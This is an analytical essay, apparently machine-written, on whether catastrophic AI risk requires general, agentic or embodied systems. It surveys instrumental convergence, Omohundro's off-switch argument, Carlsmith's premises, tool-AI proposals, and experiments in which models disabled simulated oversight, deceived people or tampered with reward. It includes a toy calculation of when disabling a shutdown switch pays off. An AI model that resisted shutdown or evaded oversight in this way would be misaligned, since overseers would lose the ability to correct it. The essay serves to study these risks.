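# Whether AI Safety Concerns Apply to Narrow Systems or Only to General and Physically Acting Ones

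## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. It covers systems ranging from hospital software that misses sick patients to hypothetical machines that nobody could switch off. Researchers have long disagreed about which systems deserve serious worry. Some hold that a catastrophe would require a system that acts on its own and is roughly as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking. Others point to specialised programs that already do damage or soon could. A common-sense view is that a program that cannot act physically can do little harm to anyone.

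Five examples make the dispute easier to follow. A bank uses a loan classifier, a program that scores each applicant and leaves the decision to staff or other software. A student uses a chatbot that can only reply in text. A company connects a similar language model to a browser, a programming environment and a payment account, making the model a software agent. A welding arm in a car plant repeats its motions inside a cage. A wheeled robot in a warehouse moves among the staff, directed by a general-purpose model that turns camera images and spoken instructions into motor commands.

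All five systems could cause serious harm, but the harms have little in common. The loan classifier could refuse credit to thousands of people for a bad reason, and none of them might find out. The chatbot could give dangerous advice or help someone who already means harm. The software agent could delete records or send money to the wrong account before anyone checked. The welding arm could kill a technician who stepped inside its cage, but it can't reach anyone outside. The mobile robot could also injure people, in unfenced places, and if it has a network connection it could make some of the software agent's mistakes as well.

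### Three separate properties

A narrow AI system does one task or a few similar ones, such as scoring loans, playing Go or designing proteins. A general-purpose system can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines the terms in nearly the same way and gives chess programs and web-search ranking as examples of narrow AI.

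Sources classify some systems differently. The same experts count AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt such models to neighbouring problems. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building machines that surpass people, lists AlphaFold as narrow and MuZero, a game-playing program, as general-purpose. "Narrow" is the more useful word for AlphaFold when the question is whether danger requires breadth, because a protein model cannot draft an email or plan a theft.

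General-purpose AI is a weaker notion than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a system about as capable as people across most cognitive work. Bengio and colleagues define AGI as human-level performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. These exclude physical tasks, so a machine with no body could qualify. Aguirre requires the level of top human experts, and he also requires high autonomy alongside high generality and intelligence. Asking whether catastrophe requires AGI is therefore a question about competence under the first definition, while Aguirre's definition makes it a question about independent action as well.

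Agency means choosing a series of actions to bring about an outcome, and it comes in degrees. A system with little agency supplies information for the user to act on, while a system with a high degree of it acts with little outside input. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide agency into four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026), which adopts these dimensions, describes efficacy as the ability to interact directly with an environment, and goal complexity as the ability to break a large objective into parts and pursue it over a long period. Because generality is a separate dimension, the scheme allows for an agent that does only one job.

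A "tool", as opposed to an agent, produces an output and stops. Aguirre's term "Tool AI" is broader. Keep the Future Human, the website of his essay, describes it as AI that is "a controllable tool for human use", and his examples include narrow agents that people can control.

Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine it controls, such as a car or a robot. Computer scientists have long distinguished embodiment from agency. Michael Wooldridge's 1999 definition of an agent, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reprint, allows for either physical sensors or "software sensors". A software agent can still affect the physical world by paying people, sending them instructions or operating networked equipment.

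| System | Narrow or general | Tool or agent | Software or body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan classifier | Narrow | Tool | Software |
| Chatbot without tools | General-purpose | Mostly tool | Software |
| Software agent | General-purpose | Agent | Software |
| Caged factory robot | Narrow | Tool, repeating a set motion | Body, fixed in place |
| Mobile robot run by a general-purpose model | General-purpose | Agent | Body, free to move |

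A narrow system can also be an agent, with or without a body. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, is an agent because it picks a long series of moves in order to win, but it has no body. A driverless taxi is a narrow agent that has one.

### Four kinds of harm

A local accident injures people who are near the machine or relying on it at the time, such as a technician in a robot's cage or a pedestrian in front of a car. It can be fatal, but the damage doesn't spread beyond the machine's location.

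Harm through repeated decisions spreads because one program handles many cases. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI as "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool from the hospital-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its inputs during development included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is known only after someone suspects sepsis. This failure did not require breadth, agency, a body or even modern AI. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, including predictions of criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical methods.

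Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of an AI system. It becomes catastrophic when the system contributes to, for example, a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Misuse doesn't require the system to have its own aims, and the system often lacks the information to distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud.

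Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. According to Bengio and colleagues, it requires that the systems be able to undermine control, that they tend to use that ability, and that people deploy them where they have the access and permissions to do so. A customer-service chatbot has fewer opportunities to undermine control than a system with cloud-computing access. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities, though the relevant ones were improving. They set aside a slower, "passive" version, in which people gradually lose control by handing over too many decisions, even though no AI system resists them.

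Much of the dispute arises because people have different items on this list in mind. Someone who calls narrow AI dangerous because of the sepsis tool does not contradict someone who says that only AGI is dangerous and is thinking of human extinction. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) similarly complained that sceptics kept dismissing AI safety by attacking one scenario, in which machines design ever better machines at runaway speed. She expected general AI to threaten humanity even if that scenario were impossible.

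Clearer labels would not end the argument, because a remedy for one harm can make another worse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that limiting who has powerful models might help contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate economic power, which they consider a danger in itself. Making models widely available has the opposite effects. A government therefore has to judge which harm is more likely.

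### The main positions

Aguirre holds that AI threatens civilisation only if it combines general competence, autonomy and high intelligence. A chess program may play moves that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess, whereas the range of things a general system will do is unpredictable. He thinks AI without all three properties carries risks of a kind that societies already manage with other powerful technologies.

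Alan Bundy, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, was similarly skeptical of alarm about narrow machines. He argued in Communications of the ACM in 2017 that their mistakes threaten individual people, not humanity. But he allowed an exception that amounts to the second position, that a narrow capability in a dangerous field is enough for safety concerns to apply. He argued that a "dumb machine" could endanger everyone if people gave it authority over weapons of mass destruction. His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of 1983 to shoot down Soviet missiles with space-based lasers. The system would have had seconds to respond, too few for a human to decide, and earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack.

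In biology, the danger is that a specialised AI skill could help a person do harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a statement that the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum of scientists, issued in London in April 2026. The forum warned that AI's improving abilities in tasks such as pathogen design are reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. The warning concerned the most advanced models rather than narrow ones. For specialised tools, BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research institute's briefing on the expert assessment of the same name, reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. That potential is far from a finished weapon, and the figure does not show how much laboratory work would still be needed to make one.

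The view that software without a body can have little effect on the world is harder to attribute to a particular author. Bundy comes closest, remarking that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not move the pieces on a physical board. But he meant this as evidence that the system was narrow, and did not claim that software is harmless.

Krakovna's argument supports the opposite view, that an AI system can be dangerous without a body. She argued that a general AI system with internet access could break into thousands of computers and copy itself onto them, after which shutting it down would be difficult or impossible. This argument assumes a very capable system, so it gives no reason to fear a narrow one such as a loan classifier.

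In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give priority to harms from the ordinary use of ordinary systems, such as entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance and the loss of whole occupations. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. But their analysis excludes military AI, and their ranking holds only if AI behaves like earlier technologies.

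### How a system comes to do the wrong thing

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective while failing to do what the designers wanted. In a boat-racing game, a program that earned points for hitting targets learned to circle the same few targets instead of finishing the race. Writers on language models often call this behaviour reward hacking.

Goal misgeneralisation looks similar from outside but has a different cause. The training signal is correct, but the system still competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a game-playing agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The reward was correct, but the coin was always in the same spot during training, so the agent had no way to tell "get the coin" from "go to that place". When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

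Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give a planner the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The usual example is an imaginary machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would make more if it had more resources and nobody turned it off, and both conditions would help with nearly any other goal. The boat and coin examples involve simple learning programs in games, whereas this claim applies only to a system that can work out what its goal requires. For that reason, most of the disagreement about loss of control is about instrumental convergence.

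### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theoretical arguments can show that a danger follows from certain assumptions, but the machines people build may not meet those assumptions. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor call the paperclip scenario speculative, meaning that further research could show that the true risk is zero.

Experiments can show that a failure happens and what triggers it, but they give little indication of how common it is outside them. Bengio and colleagues describe tests in which language models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". These tests show that the models can do this, but not whether they would under everyday instructions. Good behaviour in the laboratory has also become harder to interpret, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

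Records of deployed systems show that people have come to harm. One such record is the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* finds harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets in the monitor's entries up to August 2026. Calculating a rate of harm would also require a count of the uses that went well. Incident counts also overrepresent harms that people can trace to a product, because it is much easier to trace a crash to a car than a social problem to a recommendation algorithm. No incident record can cover a machine that does not exist yet. Individual cases have the same limit, but a well-documented one can show each step from a design decision to an injury, which a count cannot do.

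Expert surveys and laws record judgements. These matter most where there is little direct evidence, as with loss of control. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect the danger in time. A law shows what legislators could agree to regulate, which depends on politics and cost as well as danger.

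## Whether loss of control needs general competence and planning

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, made a well-known argument that a machine could escape human control. He claimed that even a robot that only plays chess would be dangerous unless its builders designed it very carefully. Without special precautions, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

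If he is right, a system can be narrow and still escape control. But the robot in his argument does far more than the chess program on a phone. Much of the disagreement is about what engineers would have to add to the phone program for the argument to apply.

### The argument from the off switch

Omohundro's chess robot picks whichever action it expects to lead to the most good chess. It can't play once it is switched off, so an action that keeps it running leads to more chess than doing nothing. The robot will therefore take that action unless doing so would prevent more chess than it saves. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) states this argument as a single conditional. Omohundro remarked that his nine-year-old nephew could follow and explain it, although some adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

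The same reasoning gives the robot a reason to acquire computers, since more computing power would let it examine more positions. It also has a reason to protect its goal. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, the robot resists being made to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The page includes exceptions, such as a system so poor that it accepts payment for changing its goals.

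As an invented example, suppose a system has a 0.9 probability of reaching its goal if people leave it running. There is a 30% chance that someone shuts it down first, in which case it fails. The system can disable its off switch, but doing so uses time and resources equivalent to a 0.05 drop in its chance of success. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Disabling the switch gives 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, so a system that picks the option with the higher value disables the switch.

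This calculation doesn't depend on what the goal is, which is the point of instrumental convergence. Disabling the switch is worthwhile whenever the chance of success multiplied by the chance of shutdown exceeds the loss from trying. Here the product is 0.27 and the loss is 0.05. The system doesn't need to fear shutdown or value its own existence. It doesn't need a precise forecast either, because with these figures any shutdown risk above about 5.6% is enough.

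Small changes to the set-up can reverse this result. If shutdown would come only after the job is finished, leaving the switch alone gives 0.9 and disabling it gives 0.85, so the system leaves it alone. The system also leaves the switch alone if its model of the world doesn't include the switch, because the model then contains no shutdown risk to remove. If the attempt to disable the switch might fail, and people would certainly shut the system down if it did, the attempt would have to work more than about 74% of the time to beat the 0.63 from leaving the switch alone.

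So the argument applies only if a system with a goal can also take an action that prevents shutdown, has a model of the world that includes the effect of that action, and plans far enough ahead for the effect to matter. Its success must also depend on staying switched on. For example, if a classifier's training rewards accuracy on each case it receives, shutting it down does not reduce its success by that measure.

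### Which narrow systems meet the conditions

The loan classifier meets none of these conditions. Its inputs describe applicants, not the computer it runs on, and it has no next step to plan.

An ordinary chess program is a harder case, because it has a goal and plans its moves. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes the most direct objection to Omohundro's example. A chess program searches through positions that the rules of chess allow, and its goal has meaning only within that search. Disabling a switch is not a chess move, so more computing power would never lead the program to do it. The paper calls such behavior "impossible by definition".

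This is correct as a description of ordinary chess software, but it doesn't settle what happens when engineers extend the search to actions in the world, a reply the author anticipates. Omohundro's robot has to be a machine with that extended search. It couldn't break into other computers without knowing something about computers, or resist its owner without knowing that the owner can switch it off, so it needs broad knowledge even though its goal is narrow. Someone who cites the robot as proof that narrow AI is dangerous is therefore describing a different machine from someone who points out that a chess program can't act outside the game.

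Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers the wider danger serious but agrees with the objection about existing game programs. He says AlphaGo plans, but only with models of the Go board. He says much the same about self-driving cars, though he admits he had not investigated them. As he understands it, a car combines route-finding on a map with short-term predictions of behaviour on the road, and neither would let it predict what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

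Training can produce useful behaviour by trial and error, without a plan. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The reward depended only on whether the seekers could see the hiders, but the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and later to lock away the ramps that the seekers used to get over the walls. The systems learned to take control of useful objects even though they were trained only in a toy world, and Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning they did. However, they could learn to use blocks and ramps only because the training games contained them. A narrow system would learn to protect its off switch in this way only if the switch had affected its reward during training.

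### Carlsmith's three properties

In his report, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith worries about machines with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the consequences of gaining or keeping power over people.

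His rough test for strategic awareness is whether the system can answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power?" about as well as a person could, and whether it uses the same knowledge when it plans. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify as a planner on that basis alone, because it isn't using the plan to choose its own actions. A system that can only answer questions might qualify, if it chooses its answers to bring about some result.

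Loss of control does not require AGI. Carlsmith deliberately avoided the term, partly because he thinks the usual contrast with narrow AI confuses the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. One powerful skill could be enough for a system to be dangerous. His examples include a hacking specialist that copies itself onto new computers, a scientific system that designs a virus, and a system skilled at social manipulation that swings an election. He still expects specialisation to reduce the risk. A planner that excelled at one kind of science but was poor at hacking, persuasion and strategy might be just as useful for curing cancer, and it would have fewer ways to seize power.

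Strategic awareness is harder to reconcile with narrowness. A system that specialises in hacking might have no other skill, but it needs to know about people, institutions and its own situation to foresee how people would respond to its copies. On Carlsmith's account, then, a dangerous system can lack general competence, but it needs a broad understanding of its surroundings. The way developers build specialised products makes this combination more plausible. Carlsmith notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, acquired fairly general abilities by predicting text before developers adapted it to tasks such as coding. A product with one job may therefore contain a model that knows about much else.

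Carlsmith's example of a failure without power-seeking is a system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms. This could do great harm, but the system doesn't break into other computers to improve its calculations or resist when engineers take over. Carlsmith thinks people can contain such failures much more easily than power-seeking ones, because the damage stays within the power the system already has.

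Carlsmith then asks what happens if the grid system gains strategic awareness and keeps its flawed objective. It could in principle keep ignoring every plan that involves seizing power, even those that would help it supply its favoured town. Training might produce this behaviour, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they see. But the system would have to overlook a useful option that its own model represents, which Carlsmith calls "a delicate dance". He treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about what to expect by default, and allows that it could be false of the systems people build.

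He also considers the objection that many people are intelligent and plan well without chasing power. He replies that their circumstances explain much of this. For most people, founding a billion-dollar company isn't worth the effort, but nearly everyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Whether seeking power is worthwhile depends on how much a system could gain and how easily. A closely supervised system with modest abilities could have the same objectives as a dangerous one and still have no good reason to pursue them by seeking power.

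### Six premises and a probability

Carlsmith turned this into an argument with six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the probability that all six premises hold.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties | 65% | 65% |
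| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5% |

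The two lowest figures concern how hard it is to make such systems safe and whether people could contain them. The case for narrow AI bears mainly on the second premise. Carlsmith gave that premise a 20% chance of being false, chiefly because planning and strategic awareness might not be very useful, in which case collections of specialised systems might handle most of the work.

Carlsmith called the numbers subjective and unstable, and in May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%. The method can overestimate or underestimate the risk. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the total. A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the six premises were false, for example if systems that lack one of the three properties seek power anyway. In 2021 Carlsmith would have added only a percentage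 point or two for all such scenarios. He therefore saw little risk of an AI takeover by systems without planning or strategic awareness, but he did not say the same about the risk from people using such systems.

### Attempts to find a narrow catastrophe

One thought experiment tries to show how a system without broad understanding could cause a catastrophe. A program that designs medicines has the goal of reducing human mortality fifty years from now. It knows a huge amount about biology and epidemiology but nothing else. Its drugs must also pass regulatory trials, which its designers encode as a few years of good health in the people who take them. Fewer people would die in fifty years' time if few were still alive by then, so the program designs a drug that helps patients for several years and then sterilises or kills them. It makes the drug spread through common colds and flu to reach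 people who never took it.

One objection is that the program isn't really narrow, because applying the concept of "mortality" requires general understanding. Even doctors find it hard to draw the line between life and death. And if the designers tried to prevent bad side effects by instructing the program to change nothing important, it would need information about what people consider important. But the program could design drugs using a crude definition of death, such as the heart having stopped. That would be enough to produce this disaster, and the crudeness of the definition may make a disaster more likely.

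The choice of goal is a bigger weakness. Medical researchers would normally ask for a lower risk of death among people now alive, which gives no reason to shrink the population. The program also has to model the size of the whole population, which is unusual for a drug designer. People would still have to examine, manufacture and distribute the drug. A program with no model of human minds can't set out to deceive them, so they could ask what the drug does and change the goal. But this safeguard works only if they ask the right question, because the program might supply just a chemical design and a list of predicted benefits, and "reduced mortality" would be true by the program's definition.

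The people in the story lose control of the drug but not of the program, which never stops anyone from switching it off. The example is specification gaming in a field where one bad output could kill millions, and the drug's delayed effect hides the danger as effectively as deception would. The case supports worrying about narrow AI in dangerous fields, but it doesn't show that a narrow system would resist correction.

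In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala asks how capable an AI would have to be to cause a catastrophe. He discusses "crucial capabilities", which could lead to catastrophe and could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and superintelligence. His 2018 summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, defines a "major strategic advantage" as a lead in technology or other assets large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. A system could have this advantage without being able to take over the world. It might act too early and fail, but still kill hundreds of millions of people.

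How much ability an AI needs to do serious harm depends on the defences against it. A given skill in designing biological weapons is more dangerous in a world that is bad at stopping epidemics. The ability doesn't have to be superhuman either. Sotala's summary gives the example of whoever commands a nuclear power's arsenal, who could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. This is a good argument that an AI could do serious harm without being superintelligent, but it doesn't explain why a narrow system would use its ability against people. The defecting machine in Sotala's own scenario is an AGI.

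Carlsmith and Sotala also combine probabilities differently. Carlsmith's catastrophe requires every premise to hold, so each premise he adds can only lower its probability. Sotala describes several routes to catastrophe, any one of which would be enough, so the total probability can only rise as routes are added. A reader who accepts both arguments still has to decide whether a narrow route is likely enough to add much.

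People can supply the goals and strategy that a narrow program lacks. Suppose an intelligence agency has a program that is extraordinarily good at breaking into computers but has no aims of its own and no grasp of politics. Staff could choose which systems it attacks, decide when it should hide and work out how an enemy would respond. Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, already worked roughly like this. It was sophisticated and destructive, but people did all the strategic thinking. With a more capable program, a small group might gain power over everyone else before any machine can plan for itself.

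The agency and its program together have all of Carlsmith's properties, but the remedies are different than for a program that has them all itself. Governments have laws, police and treaties for dealing with dangerous people, who have to communicate and therefore leave traces. One person can also direct only a limited number of programs. This scenario is misuse, as defined earlier, and it is the strongest reason to think that a catastrophe could come from software with neither general competence nor the ability to plan.

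### The proposal to build only tools

If planning in pursuit of goals makes a machine hard to control, developers could try to leave it out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI. He compared the ideal system to Google Maps, which calculates a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A much more capable system could work the same way, showing people the best plan it found and leaving the decision to them.

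Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied in the same year that a driving route is a special case. Anyone can see what a route involves, and "shortest" is a safe standard to judge it by. A long plan for curing a disease would be harder to check. People would rely on the software to select which consequences to show them, so a flaw in its standard for a good plan could do harm even if the software never acted. The medicine-designing program illustrates his point, since it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

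Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that tools would lose out to agents even if the tools were safe. For example, a trading program is slower if it has to wait for a person to approve each trade. Gwern also argued that agents would think better, because a system that chooses which data to learn from or which calculation to run next can improve faster than one that doesn't. If so, a company that sells tools has a steady commercial reason to turn them into agents.

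Eric Drexler is more hopeful about the market. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected advanced AI to take the form of many specialised services, each doing a limited job, with no single agent in charge. Carlsmith notes that specialised products often do perform better, as the best torches and cameras outperform the ones in a phone. But people carry the phone because one flexible device is cheaper and easier to manage than several separate ones. A factory owner might similarly prefer robots that don't need replacing whenever the product changes. Carlsmith adds that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems could end up behaving like one general agent, in which case checking each service separately would miss the danger.

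*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent design for a powerful AI tool. It is a research proposal, separate from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio also led. It divides agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions a system can take, intelligence is its knowledge and its ability to reason with that knowledge, and goal-directedness is its preference for some outcomes over others. According to the paper, loss of control requires all three, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger.

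A chess program is goal-directed in the sense used here, because it favours winning over losing. A classifier trained only to estimate the probability of each label is not goal-directed, because its training rewards only matching the data. If engineers weight errors on one label twice as heavily as errors on the other, the classifier acquires a slight preference. By this standard, a narrow program can have a goal and still be harmless, because it lacks the knowledge and available actions that would make the goal dangerous.

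The proposed system, "Scientist AI", has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer to a question is. The system averages over competing theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. It would keep no lasting goals, and its only possible action would be to report a probability. Bengio and colleagues argue that each question has a single correct probability, given the theories and data. A perfectly trained system therefore could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

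A prediction can still influence events. If a trusted system forecasts that a candidate will lose an election, some of that candidate's supporters may stay home. Bengio and colleagues propose asking what would happen in a world where the system doesn't exist or has no influence. They also want to use Scientist AI to supervise agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. For this to work, the supervisor must be at least as capable as the agent, so that the agent can't easily get around it.

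This is still a research plan, and nobody has built the machine. Bengio and colleagues say researchers have tried the central methods only on theories in particular fields that are short enough for a fairly small neural network to generate. The guarantee of a single correct answer depends on perfect training, which a real system would only approximate. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could easily undo the design. A user could ask the system what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. This loop would make a machine without goals part of an agent that has one. A user could do the same with an ordinary language model that only continues text.

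So the tool proposal protects against accidents better than against people who want an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept this and call for laws, security measures and treaties alongside the technical safeguards. Their design shows that great scientific ability doesn't logically require goals, but it doesn't address Gwern's point that people will add goals for profit.

Bengio and colleagues also discuss narrow agents, such as a system that drives a car or operates a drug-discovery laboratory. Developers can train these on limited data for one job and confine their actions to it. Some risk remains, but people might be able to operate them safely if their abilities are limited enough. Bengio and colleagues warn, however, that narrow systems "could engage in collusion". Several systems working together might have abilities that none has alone, so limiting each one would give less protection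 than it seems to. Collusion would still require the systems to communicate and have some reason to cooperate, and a laboratory robot and a driving program do neither by default.

Aguirre argues against combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. This approach also works by removing one ingredient, and it would allow a highly intelligent, autonomous system that was truly confined to one field. Carlsmith's example of a self-copying AI that specializes in hacking is a hard case for this rule, because it might do only one thing and still be very difficult to remove from the world's computers. Aguirre could answer that a system able to evade human countermeasures for long would have to understand people, and so wouldn't be narrow. That is reasonable, but it means a regulator couldn't rely on a product's stated purpose to decide whether it is narrow.

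### Doubts about goals and deployment

In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), Katja Grace questions the step from useful agents to dangerous ones. A "goal-directed" system could be a machine that relentlessly maximises one quantity, or something looser, like a person who gets a lot done through habit and local judgement. Businesses want systems that complete tasks, and the looser kind may be enough for that. Commercial pressure to build agents is therefore not necessarily pressure to build ones that would disable their off switches.

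Her objection applies to the toy calculation, which assumes a system that compares every option on one scale and always picks the highest-scoring one. A system that follows learned habits might never make the comparison. Carlsmith tried to avoid this problem by requiring only behaviour close enough to planning that people can predict it as planning, rather than strict maximisation. But he said that confusion about such concepts was one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead. A writer could use a weak sense of "planning" to argue that companies will build planners, then a strong sense to argue that planners seek power.

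Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* adds that seeking power is rational only if the system's aims last long enough and its incentives favour the attempt. A system that has five minutes to fetch coffee gains nothing from taking over the world if that would take longer than five minutes. He argues that the classic arguments rely heavily on machines so powerful that they could take over easily and by many different routes. A weaker machine has to consider what happens if it fails and how well it could do by cooperating. He says his own 2021 report somewhat neglected this. In the toy case, the powerful machine's attempt always works, while the weaker machine's attempt must work 76% of the time to be worth making.

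In their essay on AI as normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and they reject the idea that control depends on first giving a machine the right values. Their answer to the paperclip story is that a system that took instructions so literally would fail in small tasks long before anyone trusted it with a factory or a power station. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, for example, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

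They also separate capability from power. A system may be very good at a task, but it has only the access and authority that people give it. Engineers already limit what unreliable components can do, through restricted permissions, monitoring, and devices that cut a process off when something goes wrong. Carlsmith calls a similar category "controlling circumstances" and compares it to hiring a contractor without giving him access to the company's bank account. The disagreement is over how well such limits hold as systems improve. Carlsmith points out that a contractor with enough hacking skill might get into the account anyway.

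Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for narrow systems and for clumsy general ones, whose mistakes show up early. It is weaker for a system with strategic awareness. Bengio and colleagues argue that a machine less powerful than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, would do best to behave well until it could safely pursue those goals. Its record on small tasks would be weak evidence of how it would behave with more authority. The filter could also fail if competition leads companies to hand over authority before the record is long enough. In both cases, how much to trust a good record depends on whether testers can distinguish a reliable system from one that only appears reliable.

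A more basic objection, made in Communications of the ACM, is that language models cannot plan harm because they cannot determine what is true. Unreliable knowledge does make complicated plans fail, and a system that would lose a lot by failing has less reason to try. But the toy system only needed to represent the switch and to put the risk of shutdown above 5.6%, and a rough guess can be good enough for that. The objection is therefore a reason to expect unreliable systems to make failed or clumsy attempts, but it doesn't show that they can't make any.

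### What later evidence has tested

The parts of the argument about ability and incentives have received the most support since 2021. Carlsmith's second premise was that there would be strong incentives to build planning systems. Four years later, Bengio and colleagues described the leading AI companies as focused on building generalist agents that would plan and act across almost all the tasks people do. Companies may still find specialised tools more profitable, but they have already started building agents.

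Researchers have also begun to see the behaviour that the instrumental argument predicts. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems in experiments have deceived people when deception was a logical step towards a goal, and a leading developer saw one of its models try and fail to tamper with its own reward. Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* interprets the behaviour of o1, an OpenAI model released in 2024, as early evidence that systems are starting to resist shutdown. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and its interpretation goes further than the experiments support, because the researchers' instructions supplied much of the motive in the tests of simulated oversight described earlier.

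These results show that a language model can meet the conditions in the toy case. It can represent what a switch does and act on that when it has access to the switch, or to something that works like one. Agents have since exceeded their instructions outside such tests too, including in 2026. But the systems involved were general-purpose models with broad knowledge of computers and people. None of this evidence shows a Go program, a loan classifier or a protein model resisting an off switch.

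Carlsmith's third premise, that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, has only indirect evidence. A model's misbehavior in a test shows that training can go wrong, but not how much harder it is to get right. The later premises require far more severe failures. The trillion dollars of damage they specify is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and to prompt recalls, new laws and better safety practices. A laboratory experiment can't test whether those corrections would come fast enough.

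## Whether an AI system needs a body to do great harm

The models that tampered with simulated oversight were software running on other people's computers. Many people find that reassuring, because software has no body and somebody can unplug it. As Krakovna points out, unplugging one computer wouldn't stop a system that had copied itself onto thousands of machines, but the copies would still have no bodies.

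People who say that a dangerous AI would need a body can mean three things. Some mean that a machine can't become generally competent without experience of the physical world. Others mean that it can't break, move or injure anything without limbs of its own. Still others mean that AI systems rely on people to run power stations and make chips, and would need an enormous number of robots to manage without them. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. For example, a system might learn all it needs from text and still have to hire someone to carry a parcel. Another might control ten thousand robots and still stop working eventually if nobody repaired the electricity grid.

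### Whether competence requires a body

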